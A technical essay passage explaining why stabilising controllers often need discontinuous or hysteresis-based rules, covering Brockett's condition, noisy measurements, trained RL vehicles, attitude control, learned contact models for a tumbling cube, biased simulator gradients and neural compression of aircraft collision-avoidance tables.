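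A steeper rule thus narrows the band very quickly, as long as the measurements are exact. Now let each measurement of y be wrong by up to e, where e is less than 0.1, and consider the worst sequence of errors. If the vehicle starts at an offset smaller than e, an error of −y makes the reading zero. The vehicle then goes straight ahead and hits the obstacle, however large L is. From a start farther out, the worst error shifts the reading towards the centre by e, and the vehicle still hits if its initial offset is below

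e + (0.1 − e)·e^(−L)

where the second e, with the exponent, is the usual constant 2.718. With errors of up to 0.05, the band extends to 0.0568 on each side for L = 2 and to 0.0503 for L = 5. The steeper rule reduced it twentyfold without noise but by only about a tenth with noise. No value of L brings it below 0.05.

### The shopping cart and Brockett's condition

Some systems have no continuous solution even when nothing stands in the way. Sontag's example is a shopping cart with two fixed back wheels and a front wheel that swivels freely. Its state consists of the position (x₁, x₂) of the midpoint between the back wheels and the heading θ. The commands are the driving speed u₁ and the turning speed u₂:

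dx₁/dt = u₁ cos θ, dx₂/dt = u₁ sin θ, dθ/dt = u₂

The task is to bring the cart to the origin with heading zero. Suppose it stands at (0, 1) with heading zero, one unit to the side of its goal. It can't slide sideways, but it can turn 90 degrees clockwise, drive forward one unit and turn back to heading zero. It could also turn anticlockwise and reverse. A similar manoeuvre works from any position and heading, so the cart can always reach its goal.

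Roger Brockett's test shows why a continuous rule is nevertheless impossible. Let f(x, u) be the velocity of a system in state x under command u, with the target at x = 0. If a continuous rule stabilises the target, the velocities f(x, u) available near the target must include every sufficiently small vector, whatever its direction.

At headings between −90 and 90 degrees, the cart cannot move with velocity (0, ε, 0), a slow sideways slide without turning, for any nonzero ε. The first equation requires u₁ cos θ = 0, and cos θ is positive at these headings, so u₁ must be zero. The second equation then gives a sideways speed of zero instead of ε. The cart therefore fails the test and has no continuous stabilising rule.

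Brockett's proof shows why one missing direction is enough to rule out a continuous stabilising rule. Such a rule has a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every path to the target. The velocity arrows therefore all point inwards on the edge of a region where this quantity is below some fixed level. They still point inwards if we subtract the same small vector p from each of them. A continuous field of arrows that points inwards all round such a region must be zero somewhere inside it. At that point the original velocity equals p, so the system must be able to produce every small velocity, whatever its direction.

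The same problem affects every system that stands still when all commands are zero, has fewer commands than state variables, and moves in a combination of directions, one for each command, that are independent at the target. Wheeled robots often have this form. Unlike in the dog's case, letting the command depend on time helps. Sontag reports Jean-Michel Coron's result that continuous rules can then stabilise a broad class of such systems.

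Passing Brockett's test doesn't guarantee that a continuous rule exists. Suppose the cart may move only along circles that touch the x₁-axis at the origin, or along the axis itself. With a single command u, its motion becomes

dx₁/dt = (x₁² − x₂²)u, dx₂/dt = 2x₁x₂u

This system passes the test. At (1, 0), however, the first equation becomes dx₁/dt = u, so u must be negative to move the cart towards the origin, and at (−1, 0) it must be positive. A continuous u must therefore be zero somewhere on any path between these points that avoids the origin, and the cart would stop there permanently.

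*Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilization and Safety* (Kvalheim and Koditschek, 2021) extends Brockett's condition from single points to larger target sets and to safety. It uses the Euler characteristic, a number that depends only on a set's shape and is 1 for a point or a solid ball, 2 for a sphere's surface and 0 for a circle. If a set's Euler characteristic isn't zero, no continuous rule for the cart can stabilise it. Nor can a continuous rule keep the cart inside a bounded region with a nonzero Euler characteristic, if that means moving inwards immediately from every state on the edge. Such results are meant partly to keep researchers from using computing time to search for a Lyapunov function that cannot exist. Similarly, no amount of training data can produce a continuous controller for a task that has none.

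### Why a jump alone does not help

If no continuous rule can work, one can allow the rule to jump, which is enough when measurements are exact. Clarke, Ledyaev, Subbotin and Sontag proved that if suitable commands can bring each state to the target, some possibly discontinuous rule that depends only on the current state can do so too. They assume that a computer measures the state, holds the resulting command for a short time and then measures again. This procedure also defines the motion from a state exactly at a jump, where the usual equations of motion may have no solution.

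Measurement errors undo this success. In the circle example, the obvious rule is to move clockwise on the right half of each circle and anticlockwise on the left half, so that the cart always descends towards the origin. Suppose the cart is slightly to the left of the top, but the sensor reading puts it slightly to the right. The controller commands a clockwise motion, which takes the cart up over the top. If the next error is in the opposite direction, the cart returns to the left side. Sontag calls this oscillation chattering, and it can continue for as long as the errors put the cart on the wrong side.

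The vehicle with the obstacle behaves in the same way. Suppose it steers at full speed to the left when the reading is left of the centre line, and to the right when the reading is right of it. Near the centre, the worst errors reverse the sign of every reading, and the vehicle zigzags into the obstacle. Random errors are much less dangerous. If they are spread evenly between −e and e and change with every reading, a vehicle at offset y from the centre line gets the correct sign with probability (1 + |y|/e)/2. Its average sideways speed is then the full speed times y/e, so the noise in effect turns the jump into a ramp. Wrong readings also move the vehicle off the centre line, and it then tends to keep moving away. A crash requires either bad luck or errors that persistently point the wrong way.

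Sontag describes a theorem showing that a system has a rule that tolerates small errors, even with arbitrarily fast measurements, if and only if it has a Lyapunov function with a continuous slope. When the velocity depends linearly on the commands, as it does for the cart and for a vehicle that sets its own velocity, such a function exists only if a continuous stabilising rule exists. For these systems, any task that forces the rule to jump therefore makes it sensitive to noise. This isn't true of all other systems, and Sontag gives an example with velocities u₂u₃, u₁u₃ and u₁u₂ that has a robust discontinuous rule but no continuous one.

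Jongeneel, Scolamiero and Johansson (2026), in *On Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability*, likewise remark that a task without a continuous rule typically has no robust discontinuous one either. They study a milder kind of jump, which occurs only at the target. For example, a vehicle that must always move at speed 1 fails Brockett's test because it has no small velocities, but it can head for the target from anywhere. They therefore propose a test that requires only that every direction be available. The nonholonomic integrator, a standard system to which the cart's equations can be converted, fails this test too, so a jump at the target cannot make up for its missing direction.

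### How memory helps

The controller can avoid chattering by storing a side, left or right, and steering that way at sideways speed s. It changes the stored side only when the reading is more than a margin m past the centre line on the other side. This method is called hysteresis switching, and thermostats use it too.

If errors are at most 0.05 and the margin is 0.06, a vehicle on the centre line with "left" in memory never gives a reading more than 0.05 to the right, so it keeps going left. If it starts to the right of the line, a reading there may make it switch to "right". It could then switch back only after a reading more than 0.06 to the left, which would require its true position to be more than 0.01 to the left, and this can't happen because it is now moving right. The vehicle therefore switches at most once if the margin is greater than the largest possible error.

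Remembering the chosen side can make the vehicle move farther and faster. With "left" in memory, a vehicle that starts as far as 0.11 to the right of the centre line may, because of sensor errors, cross the whole width of the obstacle, even though it would have missed it by going straight ahead. To reach 0.1 on the left in time, it needs a sideways speed of 0.21, while a jump rule with perfect sensors needs only 0.1. In general, the required speed is 0.1 + m + e. Noisier sensors need a larger margin, so the vehicle must move faster or start turning earlier.

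Sontag describes a related remedy, holding each command for a minimum time. In the example, a hold of at least 2e/s carries the vehicle out of the zone where the sign of the reading is uncertain. At s = 0.21 this is 0.48, almost half the journey, during which the vehicle does not react to anything new. The hold must be short enough to keep the system stable but long enough to prevent chattering. The theorem behind this method allows measurement errors up to a constant times the shortest hold, and guarantees only that the state will reach a small neighbourhood of the target and stay there. Sontag also mentions another solution, in which the controller has an internal model of the system and resets it only when the model's prediction differs substantially from the measurement.

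The loop argument doesn't rule out such controllers, because two dogs at the same place can now remember different sides and run in different directions. When one dog switches and its neighbour doesn't, the loop breaks. A small error can shift where a dog switches, but it can't make the dog switch back immediately.

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden changes of a stored value. Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, designed a hybrid controller for a point that can move in any direction among separate ellipsoidal obstacles. In one mode, the point heads straight for the target. Near an obstacle, the controller switches to one of two avoidance modes, in which the point keeps a constant distance from the surface while moving towards an auxiliary point. The regions for the different modes overlap, which provides the hysteresis.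 Berkane and colleagues prove that the point reaches the target from every starting position outside the obstacles without hitting any of them. The controller's formulas contain the centre and shape of each obstacle, so it needs this information in advance.

Wang and Tayebi use the Lyapunov function itself to decide when to switch. Their function V(x, θ) depends on the state x and a stored variable θ. This variable can stay constant or change gradually as the system moves, but the controller makes it jump only when the jump lowers V by at least a fixed gap δ:

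V(x, θ) − (the smallest V(x, θ′) over the permitted values θ′) ≥ δ

V is never negative and never rises between switches. If it starts at V₀, there can be at most V₀/δ switches, so chattering is impossible. Finding a suitable V is difficult, because at every unwanted resting point some other value of θ must lower V by more than δ. A switch also makes the command jump, which can strain a motor. Wang and Tayebi add a mechanism that smooths the command.

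### A trained vehicle that hits the obstacle

de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, tested whether trained controllers have this fault. They used reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Their simulated vehicle moves forward at speed 1 and has five possible sideways speeds, from −1 to 1. It has to pass an obstacle on the centre line and reach a target three units ahead. The reward treats left and right alike.

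De Priester and colleagues trained the controller with Deep Q-Network, a method in which a network estimates the future reward of each action and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. The estimates are continuous, but the chosen action can jump when a different action's estimate becomes the highest. The trained vehicle passed the obstacle on the left from roughly the left half of the track and on the right from roughly the right half. They then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measured offset and started the vehicle at offsets of 0.15, 0 and −0.15. It passed the obstacle on the expected side from the two outer points but crashed when it started on the centre line.

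De Priester and colleagues add hysteresis to the trained controller. They first look for critical points, which are states where vehicles starting close by on opposite sides travel in opposite directions and stay on their own sides. They found these around a point 0.4 along the centre line. The details of the automatic search are in the published code rather than the paper. The critical points divide the track into two regions. The researchers make these regions overlap by running the motion backwards in time from near the critical points and adding the states it reaches to each region. They then train a separate controller for each enlarged region. The vehicle switches controllers only when it leaves the current controller's region.

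They repeated the test from five starting points: the previous three and two more at 0.055 on either side. With the same noise sequence, the original controller again crashed on a path near the critical point, while the new one steered past the obstacle to the target. From the two added points, which side it passed on depended on which controller was active at the start.

De Priester and colleagues state that the overlap must be wider than the magnitude of the noise, and they infer from these runs that it is at least 0.11 wide. However, an overlap of 0.11 doesn't guarantee success if the errors can range from −0.1 to 0.1. With thresholds at 0.055 on either side, a vehicle on the centre line could get a reading of −0.1 and then one of 0.1, and switch both times. The overlap must be wider than 0.2 to protect against the worst sequence of errors. It may be that wide, but we can't tell from the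 starting points they report.

The main drawback is extra training. De Priester and colleagues expect the second round to take no more computation than the first, because it starts from the trained controller and neither new network has to learn opposite commands for nearly identical states. Even so, the two rounds together could take up to twice as much computation as the first alone. Finding the critical points may be a bigger problem in practice. Both of their test problems have only two state variables, so one can see the divide on a plot, which isn't possible for a robot with dozens.

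### Turning a body to a chosen attitude

The same difficulty arises in rotation, even without an obstacle. A wheel has to turn to a chosen angle, and a rule sets its turning speed from its current angle. The wheel must turn backwards when it is 1 degree past the target and forwards when it is 359 degrees past, which is the same as 1 degree short. If the speed varies continuously with the angle, it must be zero somewhere between 1 and 359 degrees, and a wheel that starts there stays there.

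De Priester and colleagues also trained a controller for this problem, modelled as a point moving on a circle. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, in which the network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve from which the controller draws its command. With noise of magnitude 0.1, or 5.7 degrees, the point reached the target from 144 and 198 degrees. From 180 degrees it was still near its starting point after 4 seconds, although at full speed it could have covered the half-circle in 3.14 seconds. After they added hysteresis, the point reached the target from 180 degrees too. The two regions overlapped between about 157 and 203 degrees, a width of 47 degrees, which is well over twice the noise.

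A satellite or drone can rotate about any axis, so its attitude (its orientation in space) has three degrees of freedom. Malisoff, Krichman and Sontag point out in *Global Stabilization for Systems Evolving on Manifolds* that Milnor's theorem covers this case. The set of all attitudes cannot be stretched into ordinary three-dimensional space, so no continuous rule can bring a rigid body to one attitude from every start. They also prove that a discontinuous rule can bring a system to its target on any smooth state space, including this one, if the system can reach that target.

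Engineers often describe attitudes with unit quaternions, sets of four numbers. A rotation by an angle φ about an axis n has the quaternion

q = (cos(φ/2), n·sin(φ/2))

Adding 360 degrees to φ changes the sign of all four numbers but leaves the attitude the same, so every attitude has two quaternions, q and −q. The target attitude, with no rotation, can be written as either (1, 0, 0, 0) or (−1, 0, 0, 0).

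Suppose a controller turns the body at a rate proportional to −n·sin(φ/2). This rule is a continuous function of the quaternion, and it always increases the first number, q₀ = cos(φ/2), until it reaches 1. If the body is 10 degrees from its target but its quaternion is the one for 350 degrees, q₀ is −0.996, and the controller turns the body back through 350 degrees instead of forward through 10. Even a body already on target can make a full turn after a slight disturbance if q₀ is near −1. This fault, which engineers call unwinding, arises because the controller responds differently to two quaternions that describe the same attitude.

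Reversing the sign of the quaternion whenever q₀ is negative prevents unwinding, because the body then takes the shorter way. The command now depends only on the attitude, and it has to jump, here at a half-turn from the target. Near that point, noisy measurements can repeatedly reverse the direction of rotation. Hysteresis solves this problem as well. If the controller keeps its direction until q₀ has passed zero by 0.1, it switches at 191.5 degrees instead of 180. At worst, the body turns through 191.5 degrees when 168.5 would have been enough. Wang and Tayebi list attitude control among the successful applications of hybrid methods similar to theirs.

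### Jumps in rotation codes

Networks that estimate an object's orientation from an image have a related problem, which Zhou and co-authors discussed in 2019. In a flat scene, the network might be trained to output an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. Orientations of 179 and −179 degrees are only 2 degrees apart, so their images are almost identical, but the target outputs differ by 358 degrees. A continuous network has to output every angle from 179 down to −179 within a narrow range of images. If it can't distinguish the two images and is trained with squared error, it learns their average, 0 degrees, which is the opposite orientation. Training the network to output the cosine and sine of the angle instead removes the jump.

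Representing three-dimensional rotations with three or four numbers always leaves a jump somewhere. The set of all rotations has no edge, like the surface of a sphere, but it has three dimensions, and it doesn't fit into three-dimensional space without a tear. Quaternions use four numbers and still have a jump. When an object makes one full turn in front of a camera, a quaternion that changes continuously goes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (−1, 0, 0, 0). But the first and last images are the same, so a network must give the same output for both, and that output has to jump during the turn. A training error that counts q and −q as equally correct doesn't remove this jump, because a continuous output that stays correct throughout the turn would still end with the opposite sign.

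Six numbers are enough to represent an object's attitude, because the network can output two three-dimensional arrows that show where two of the object's axes point. A fixed calculation scales the first arrow to length 1, removes any part of the second that is parallel to the first, scales the remainder to length 1, and derives the third axis from the other two. The result changes continuously with the output unless an arrow has length zero or the two are parallel. If an object never turns more than, say, 90 degrees from a reference attitude, three numbers work well, because the data do not come near the jump.

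A better encoding of orientation doesn't help when the image is ambiguous. A plain square box looks the same after a quarter-turn, so several orientations are correct, and a network trained with squared error again predicts their average. A better encoding also doesn't make the control problem continuous. A controller that receives all six numbers without error still can't use a continuous command to bring a body to one attitude from every starting attitude, because the obstruction comes from the set of attitudes, whatever numbers describe it.

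## Predicting a cube that hits the floor

A vehicle that faces an obstacle needs a command that jumps from one value to another. When solid objects collide, their velocities also jump, and a learned model has to predict the change. For example, a plastic cube dropped onto a wooden table loses its downward speed in less than 7 milliseconds, the time between two frames of a fast camera.

The cube's final position can also jump. If the cube lands on an edge, it falls towards whichever side of the line of contact its centre of mass is on, even if the offset is slight. For a cube 10 cm wide that pivots about a fixed edge, a small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every tenth of a second, so a lean of 1 degree puts the cube flat on its side in about 0.44 seconds. Near the balance point, a sensor error of 1 degree can therefore reverse the predicted direction of the fall.

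### Stiffness

Real objects deform a little on contact, and stiffness is the force per unit of deformation. Many simulators imitate this by letting objects sink slightly into each other and pushing them apart with an imaginary spring and damper. In MuJoCo, a simulator that roboticists use widely, the depth r to which an object sinks into the floor roughly follows

d²r/dt² = −b·dr/dt − k·r

where k is the stiffness per unit of mass and b is the damping. When b = 2√k, the object returns to the surface without bouncing. In that case, an object that arrives at speed v reaches its greatest depth, v/(2.72√k), after 1/√k seconds. At 1 m/s and k = 100 it sinks 37 mm in 100 milliseconds, and at k = 2,500 it sinks 7 mm in 20 milliseconds.

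A learned model has to reproduce what happens in one time step. Suppose the simulator computes the contact force once every 6.74 milliseconds. Apart from the effect of gravity, an object just above the surface keeps its speed for that step, while an object just below it loses a fraction 2√k × 0.00674 of its speed, which is 13% for k = 100 and 67% for k = 2,500. A continuous network's worst-case error is at least half the jump between these two cases, so this minimum is five times larger on the stiffer floor.

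### The 2021 cube experiment

Parmar and colleagues measured the effect of stiffness on learning. They simulated a 10 cm cube thrown onto a flat floor in MuJoCo, using three values of k and adjusting the damping to match. The cube's state has 13 numbers: three for its position, four for its orientation and six for its velocity and spin. For each stiffness, they generated 10,000 throws for training and 1,000 for evaluation. They added noise of about 1 mm and 1 degree to imitate camera tracking. The main networks read the last 16 states and output the next velocity. They tuned the training settings separately for each stiffness so that every network could perform well.

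With noisy measurements, even a perfect model makes errors, and stiff contact magnifies them. To allow for this, they also started the exact simulator from the noisy states and split the network's error into three parts:

test error = exact simulator's error + (training error − exact simulator's error) + (test error − training error)

The exact simulator's error comes from the noise. The middle part measures how badly the network fits its training data, and the last part, the generalisation error, measures how much worse it does on new data.

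| Setting | k | Deepest penetration | Exact simulator's one-step error | Its position error over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 100 | 40 mm | 0.0032 | 2.9% of cube width |
| Medium | 300 | 26 mm | 0.011 | 3.6% |
| Hard | 2,500 | 12 mm | 0.084 | 4.3% |

The exact simulator's one-step error was about 26 times larger for hard contact than for soft, but it accounted for only about half of the networks' training error on hard contact. With large training sets, the remaining training error and the generalisation error were both nearly ten times larger for hard contact than for soft. Increasing the training set from 50 to 5,000 throws cut the generalisation error more than a hundredfold for soft and medium contact, but less than tenfold for hard contact.

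The exact simulator's error isn't quite a lower limit, because the simulator received only the latest noisy state. The networks received sixteen states and could in principle have averaged out some of the noise. If anything, they fell further short of what was possible than the split suggests.

Parmar and colleagues then made rollouts of 50 steps, about a third of a second, which is long enough for the cube to hit the floor and tumble. The learned models' errors were at least ten times those of the exact simulator. Hard-contact models trained on up to 5,000 throws did worse than soft-contact models trained on 50. Accuracy over one step was a poor guide to accuracy over a rollout. Networks that read several past states always beat plain networks at predicting one step, but did worse in hard-contact rollouts. The researchers suspect that these networks partly extrapolate the recent motion,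 which fails when the velocity changes abruptly.

Even the hard setting, which is close to MuJoCo's default, made contact much softer than it is for a real cube. The simulated cube sank into the floor by more than a tenth of its width, while a real one often deforms too little to see. Simulated benchmarks that keep the default may therefore make contact look easier to learn than it is. The experiment used no physical cube and no control input, so it doesn't show how much the errors would harm a controller.

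### Letting the equations of contact make the jump

Pfrommer and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had already proposed a repair in 2020. When a cube hits the floor its velocity jumps, but its distance from the floor changes smoothly. Their method, ContactNets, therefore learns the distance φ as a function of the cube's position and orientation. A conventional solver then finds the impulse λ, the push that the floor delivers during a time step, from the rules

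φ ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, φ·λ = 0

Under these rules, objects can't overlap, and the floor can't pull on an object and can push it only on contact. The method also learns a quantity that describes sliding and friction. As with the energy functions used in robot imitation, the learned function is smooth and the solver produces the jump.

A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows that training such a model with ordinary squared error doesn't work well. A small object starts at a height of 1 m with upward velocity v, flies for one second, and stops without bouncing if it hits the floor. Without a floor, it would end at height 1 + v − 4.905 with velocity v − 9.81. With the floor at height zero, an object with v just below 3.905 hits it and ends at rest, while one with v just above 3.905 is still falling at 5.9 m/s.

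Suppose the model already accounts for gravity and has to learn only the height h of the floor. For each recorded flight, it predicts that the cube is at rest if h is above the height the cube would have reached without a floor, and still falling if h is below it. The squared error in velocity jumps when h crosses one of these heights and is constant between them, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

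ContactNets instead measures how well a contact at height h would explain each recorded flight. Subtracting the effect of gravity from the observed change in velocity gives the impulse F that the floor must have delivered. If the object ended at height z′, the error is the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

(z′ − h)²λ² + (F − λ)²

The first term penalises a push from a floor that the object isn't touching, and the second penalises a push of the wrong size. The best choice is λ = F/(1 + (z′ − h)²), which leaves an error of

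F²(z′ − h)²/(1 + (z′ − h)²)

For each flight that hit the floor, this error falls smoothly as h approaches the height where the object came to rest. Flights with F = 0 add nothing to the error. The three-dimensional version also penalises penetration, as well as friction that doesn't properly oppose sliding. Finding the best λ is a convex problem, one without false minima, because the data already include the object's motion after the contact.

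Pfrommer and colleagues tested ContactNets on 570 recorded throws of a real acrylic cube. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network to predict the contact impulse directly, using the same free-flight dynamics. In the ordinary network's predicted trajectories, the cube sank into the table by more than 20% of its width on average, and more training throws didn't significantly reduce this. The average for the better version of ContactNets was just under 2%. Penetration also makes later errors worse, because the training data contain no examples of a cube partly inside the table. With 32 training throws, ContactNets predicted position about as accurately as the ordinary network did with 256, and it predicted rotation more accurately.

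The method needs much prior knowledge. The designer must supply the masses and the equations of free flight, and assume that objects are rigid, that they don't bounce, and that friction follows the standard law for dry surfaces. The better version also assumes that only the cube's corners touch a flat floor, and its training started from the true corner positions with substantial errors added. A more flexible version adds a network to this geometry. A network alone was difficult to train, because a randomly initialised network may put a "ceiling" above the cube instead of a floor below it. The researchers also covered the real cube's corners with a thin, slippery gel to make the contacts more regular.

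Bouncing needs a different rule, so *Learning Contact Dynamics using Physically Structured Neural Networks* (Hochlehnert, Sæmundsson and colleagues, 2021) builds in the law that a bounce multiplies the velocity perpendicular to the surface by −e, where e runs from 0 for no bounce to 1 for a perfect one. A separate network estimates the probability that an object is in contact. In simulations that included a bouncing ball and a Newton's cradle, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the key to learning contact was an idealised touch signal, which gave the network the true times of contact during training. A camera doesn't provide this signal, but a robot with touch sensors might.

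### Graph networks without rules for contact

*Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics* (Allen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023) disputes that a network needs explicit rules for contact. Its graph network simulators predicted real cube throws more accurately than highly engineered robotics simulators, even when trained on only 8 to 16 throws.

A graph network describes an object by points on its surface, such as the corners of a cube, with links that carry information about relative positions. A small network computes a message for each link from the two points it joins. Each point adds up the messages it receives, and after one or more rounds another small network outputs the point's acceleration a. The new position follows from the last two:

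p(t+1) = 2p(t) − p(t−1) + a(t)

where a is measured in units that absorb the time step. Finally, a fixed calculation finds the position and orientation of the rigid cube that best fit the predicted points, which keeps the cube from deforming.

The most direct response to the 2021 experiment uses the same three sets of simulated throws, on which the graph networks' accuracy depended little on stiffness. A network trained on 8,196 hard throws also correctly predicted which way the cube would fall, even at angles within a fraction of a degree of the 45-degree balance point. One trained on only 256 real throws predicted the wrong direction at 44.75 degrees but was otherwise right on both sides of the balance point.

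This success is consistent with the mathematics because the simulator is still a continuous function. It is steep enough that it gets only a few starting angles near the balance point wrong. The small networks inside the simulator worked about as well with smooth units as with ReLU units, which have a kink.

The new result is consistent with what Parmar and colleagues measured, since their networks read the state as a single list of 13 numbers. When Allen and colleagues removed the surface points and predicted the motion of the whole cube from its past velocities, the errors became very large and the cube again sank into the floor. But the new result does refute the broader conclusion that general-purpose deep learning can't handle stiff contact. The results differ mainly because the networks represent the cube differently. Easier contact can't explain the difference, because the simulated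 data were the same and the real throws were stiffer than the simulated ones.

A likely reason is that whether a single corner touches the floor depends only on that corner's height, whereas in a list of 13 numbers describing the whole cube, the boundary between touching and not touching depends on position and orientation together, in a complicated way. The same small networks process all eight corners, so every throw provides several examples of the same simple rule. The designer still has to specify that the cube is rigid and that its surface points matter, but not the masses, a friction law or the rule that a floor can only push.

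### Newer contact simulators

These tests involved one cube on a flat surface. *Benchmarking Rigid Body Contact Models* notes that research on learned contact has typically used single objects with well-behaved physical properties. Later graph networks have moved beyond such objects. *Scaling Face Interaction Graph Networks to Real World Scenes* (2024) reports that a network trained on simulated objects with exact shapes still worked with noisy shapes reconstructed from images of real scenes. Intricate objects can require too much memory because their graphs need many points and links.

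In *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied collisions between two cubes with only three real recordings of about 20 frames each. They adjusted MuJoCo's friction and contact settings until its motions resembled the recordings, which reduced a combined error in position and angle on test recordings from 1.14 to 0.73. They then trained a graph network on 3,000 trajectories generated with the adjusted simulator. On 14 new real recordings, the network was about as accurate as the adjusted MuJoCo, with slightly smaller position errors. The same network did worse when trained on rotated copies of the three real recordings.

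This shows that a graph network can copy a good contact simulator, but not that it can learn rigid contact from real-world data alone. Huang and colleagues say their main limitation is that the method depends on the adjusted simulator. The network also doesn't have to learn which surfaces are close enough to touch, because a conventional algorithm finds them.

Other recent simulators build in more physics. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) models robots made of rods and cables. It uses equations for the motors' effects and the passive forces, and a graph network only for contact with the ground. *TRACE* (2026) simulates grains that slide, pile up and collapse. Friction between two grains depends on how they have moved since they first touched, so the simulator stores a memory for each contact and keeps it as other contacts form and break. Its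 networks predict the forces between grains, but fixed rules make these forces equal and opposite and cap friction at its physical limit. On two benchmarks, its position error in long rollouts was 31% to 62% lower than that of two earlier graph simulators. TRACE differs from them in both its memory and its force rules, so these figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

### When the slope misses the jump

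An accurate contact model can still mislead a training algorithm. A differentiable simulator returns both the outcome of a command and the slope, which is how much the outcome would change if the command changed slightly. Engineers can use these slopes to improve a controller by gradient descent, which is often much faster than trial and error.

Suppose a robot has to push a cube over onto its next face. It chooses a strength u, and a random disturbance w, drawn from a bell curve of width 1, changes the actual strength to u + w. The cube topples if u + w exceeds 5. The cost is 0.1 per unit of strength, plus 1 if the cube doesn't topple.

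At u = 5, half the pushes fail. Raising u slightly adds 0.1 per unit to the cost of effort but lowers the probability of failure by 0.4 per unit, so the slope of the average cost is −0.3 and the robot should push harder. The simulator's slopes have the opposite sign. In any single trial the cube either topples or stays put, and a tiny change in strength almost never alters that, so the only slope is the 0.1 for effort. Averaging over any number of trials still gives 0.1, so gradient descent weakens the push until it reaches zero, where the average cost is 1. The best strength is about 6.66, with an average cost of about 0.71.

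*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) identifies this bias in the first-order estimate, which is the average of the slopes. The zeroth-order estimate avoids the bias because it uses costs instead of slopes. It multiplies each trial's cost by its disturbance w and averages the products. If stronger pushes tend to have lower costs, the average is negative. At u = 5, its expected value is −0.3, which is correct.

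The drawback of the zeroth-order estimate is that it is noisy. With 100 trials, it is typically off by about 0.1, though subtracting the typical cost of 1 from each trial's cost beforehand reduces the error to about 0.02. The noise is harder to remove in a long task with many commands, because the disturbances to all the other commands also affect the cost.

Softening the contact can still produce slope estimates with the wrong sign. If a ramp 0.01 wide replaces the jump at 5, the cost of failure falls from 1 to 0 along it. The slope on the ramp is −100, and a push at u = 5 lands there with a probability of about 0.004. The expected slope is again 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. But in a batch of 100 trials, there is a 67% chance that no push lands on the ramp, and the estimate is then 0.1, which has the wrong sign. If one push does, the estimate is −0.9, three times the expected slope. This is the empirical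 bias described in the 2022 paper. A ramp 1 unit wide would give reliable slopes, but the controller would then train on a much softer contact than the real one.

To fix this, the paper combines the two estimates, relying on the slopes where the outcome changes smoothly and on the costs near a jump. This requires detecting the jump. Earlier work did so by checking the slopes against a confidence interval around the zeroth-order estimate. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler test that has one adjustable setting and remains reliable with few samples.

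They also question whether bias is the main obstacle in practice. On simulated robotics tasks, they obtained strong results without detecting jumps, by weighting each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance at every time step. This weighting alone would fail in the cube example, because the slopes are all exactly 0.1, so their variance is zero and the wrong estimate would get all the weight. Its success on the robotics tasks suggests that noise was the bigger problem there, but bias could still do harm in tasks where success depends on crossing a sharp threshold.

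Huang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating the set of surfaces that might touch as fixed within each time step. They include pairs that are close but not yet touching, so that a small movement shouldn't add or remove an important contact. They used the resulting slopes to find how fast one cube must move to knock another onto a target, and the search succeeded within 10 rounds. In this task, the second cube's final position changes gradually with the first cube's speed, provided that they collide. If the first cube were too slow to reach the second, a small increase in speed wouldn't change where the second one ended up, and an exact slope would be zero. The researchers optimised only this initial speed and left tests with a controller that reacts during the motion to future work.

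## Aircraft collision advisories compressed into networks

A collision avoidance system tells a pilot to climb or descend, or to turn left or right. Like the vehicle steering around an obstacle, it has to switch abruptly between opposite instructions. The aircraft themselves move smoothly as they approach each other, unlike a cube hitting the floor, whose motion changes abruptly.

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which became mandatory in the United States after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS follows hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, works out whether a climb or a descent would separate the aircraft more, and picks the mildest advisory that separates them enough. TCAS gives many unnecessary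 alerts in busy airspace, and engineers find it hard to predict what else will change when they adjust a rule. The successor to TCAS, ACAS X, therefore gets its advisories from an optimisation. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns.

### A table of scores

The designers of ACAS X model an encounter as a game of chance in which each advisory changes the probabilities of what happens next. Near-collisions cost many points and alerts cost a few. A computer works backwards from the possible outcomes to a score Q(s, a), the expected result of issuing advisory a in state s and the best advisories from then on. In flight, the system takes the advisory with the highest score:

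a* = the a that maximises Q(s, a)

The horizontal part of ACAS Xu has five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to either side. The state has seven variables. Five describe the geometry seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading and the two speeds. The sixth is the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically. The seventh is the previous advisory, which gives the system a memory. After a weak right turn, the table favours further right turns, much as hysteresis switching favours the side already chosen.

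*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a table of scores in which seven numbers describe each state. Engineers had already thinned out the table by a factor of 180, but it still covered 120 million states, with five scores for each, and took up more than 2 GB. Older avionics computers would need a version under 120 MB, and they are expensive to replace because new hardware needs certification.

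### Fitting a network to the scores

Julian and colleagues trained a network to output the five scores, and ordinary code picks the highest. Most of the scores vary smoothly, and the jump arises when the code compares them. The network therefore avoids the strip of intermediate outputs that a continuous network would produce if it output the turn rate directly.

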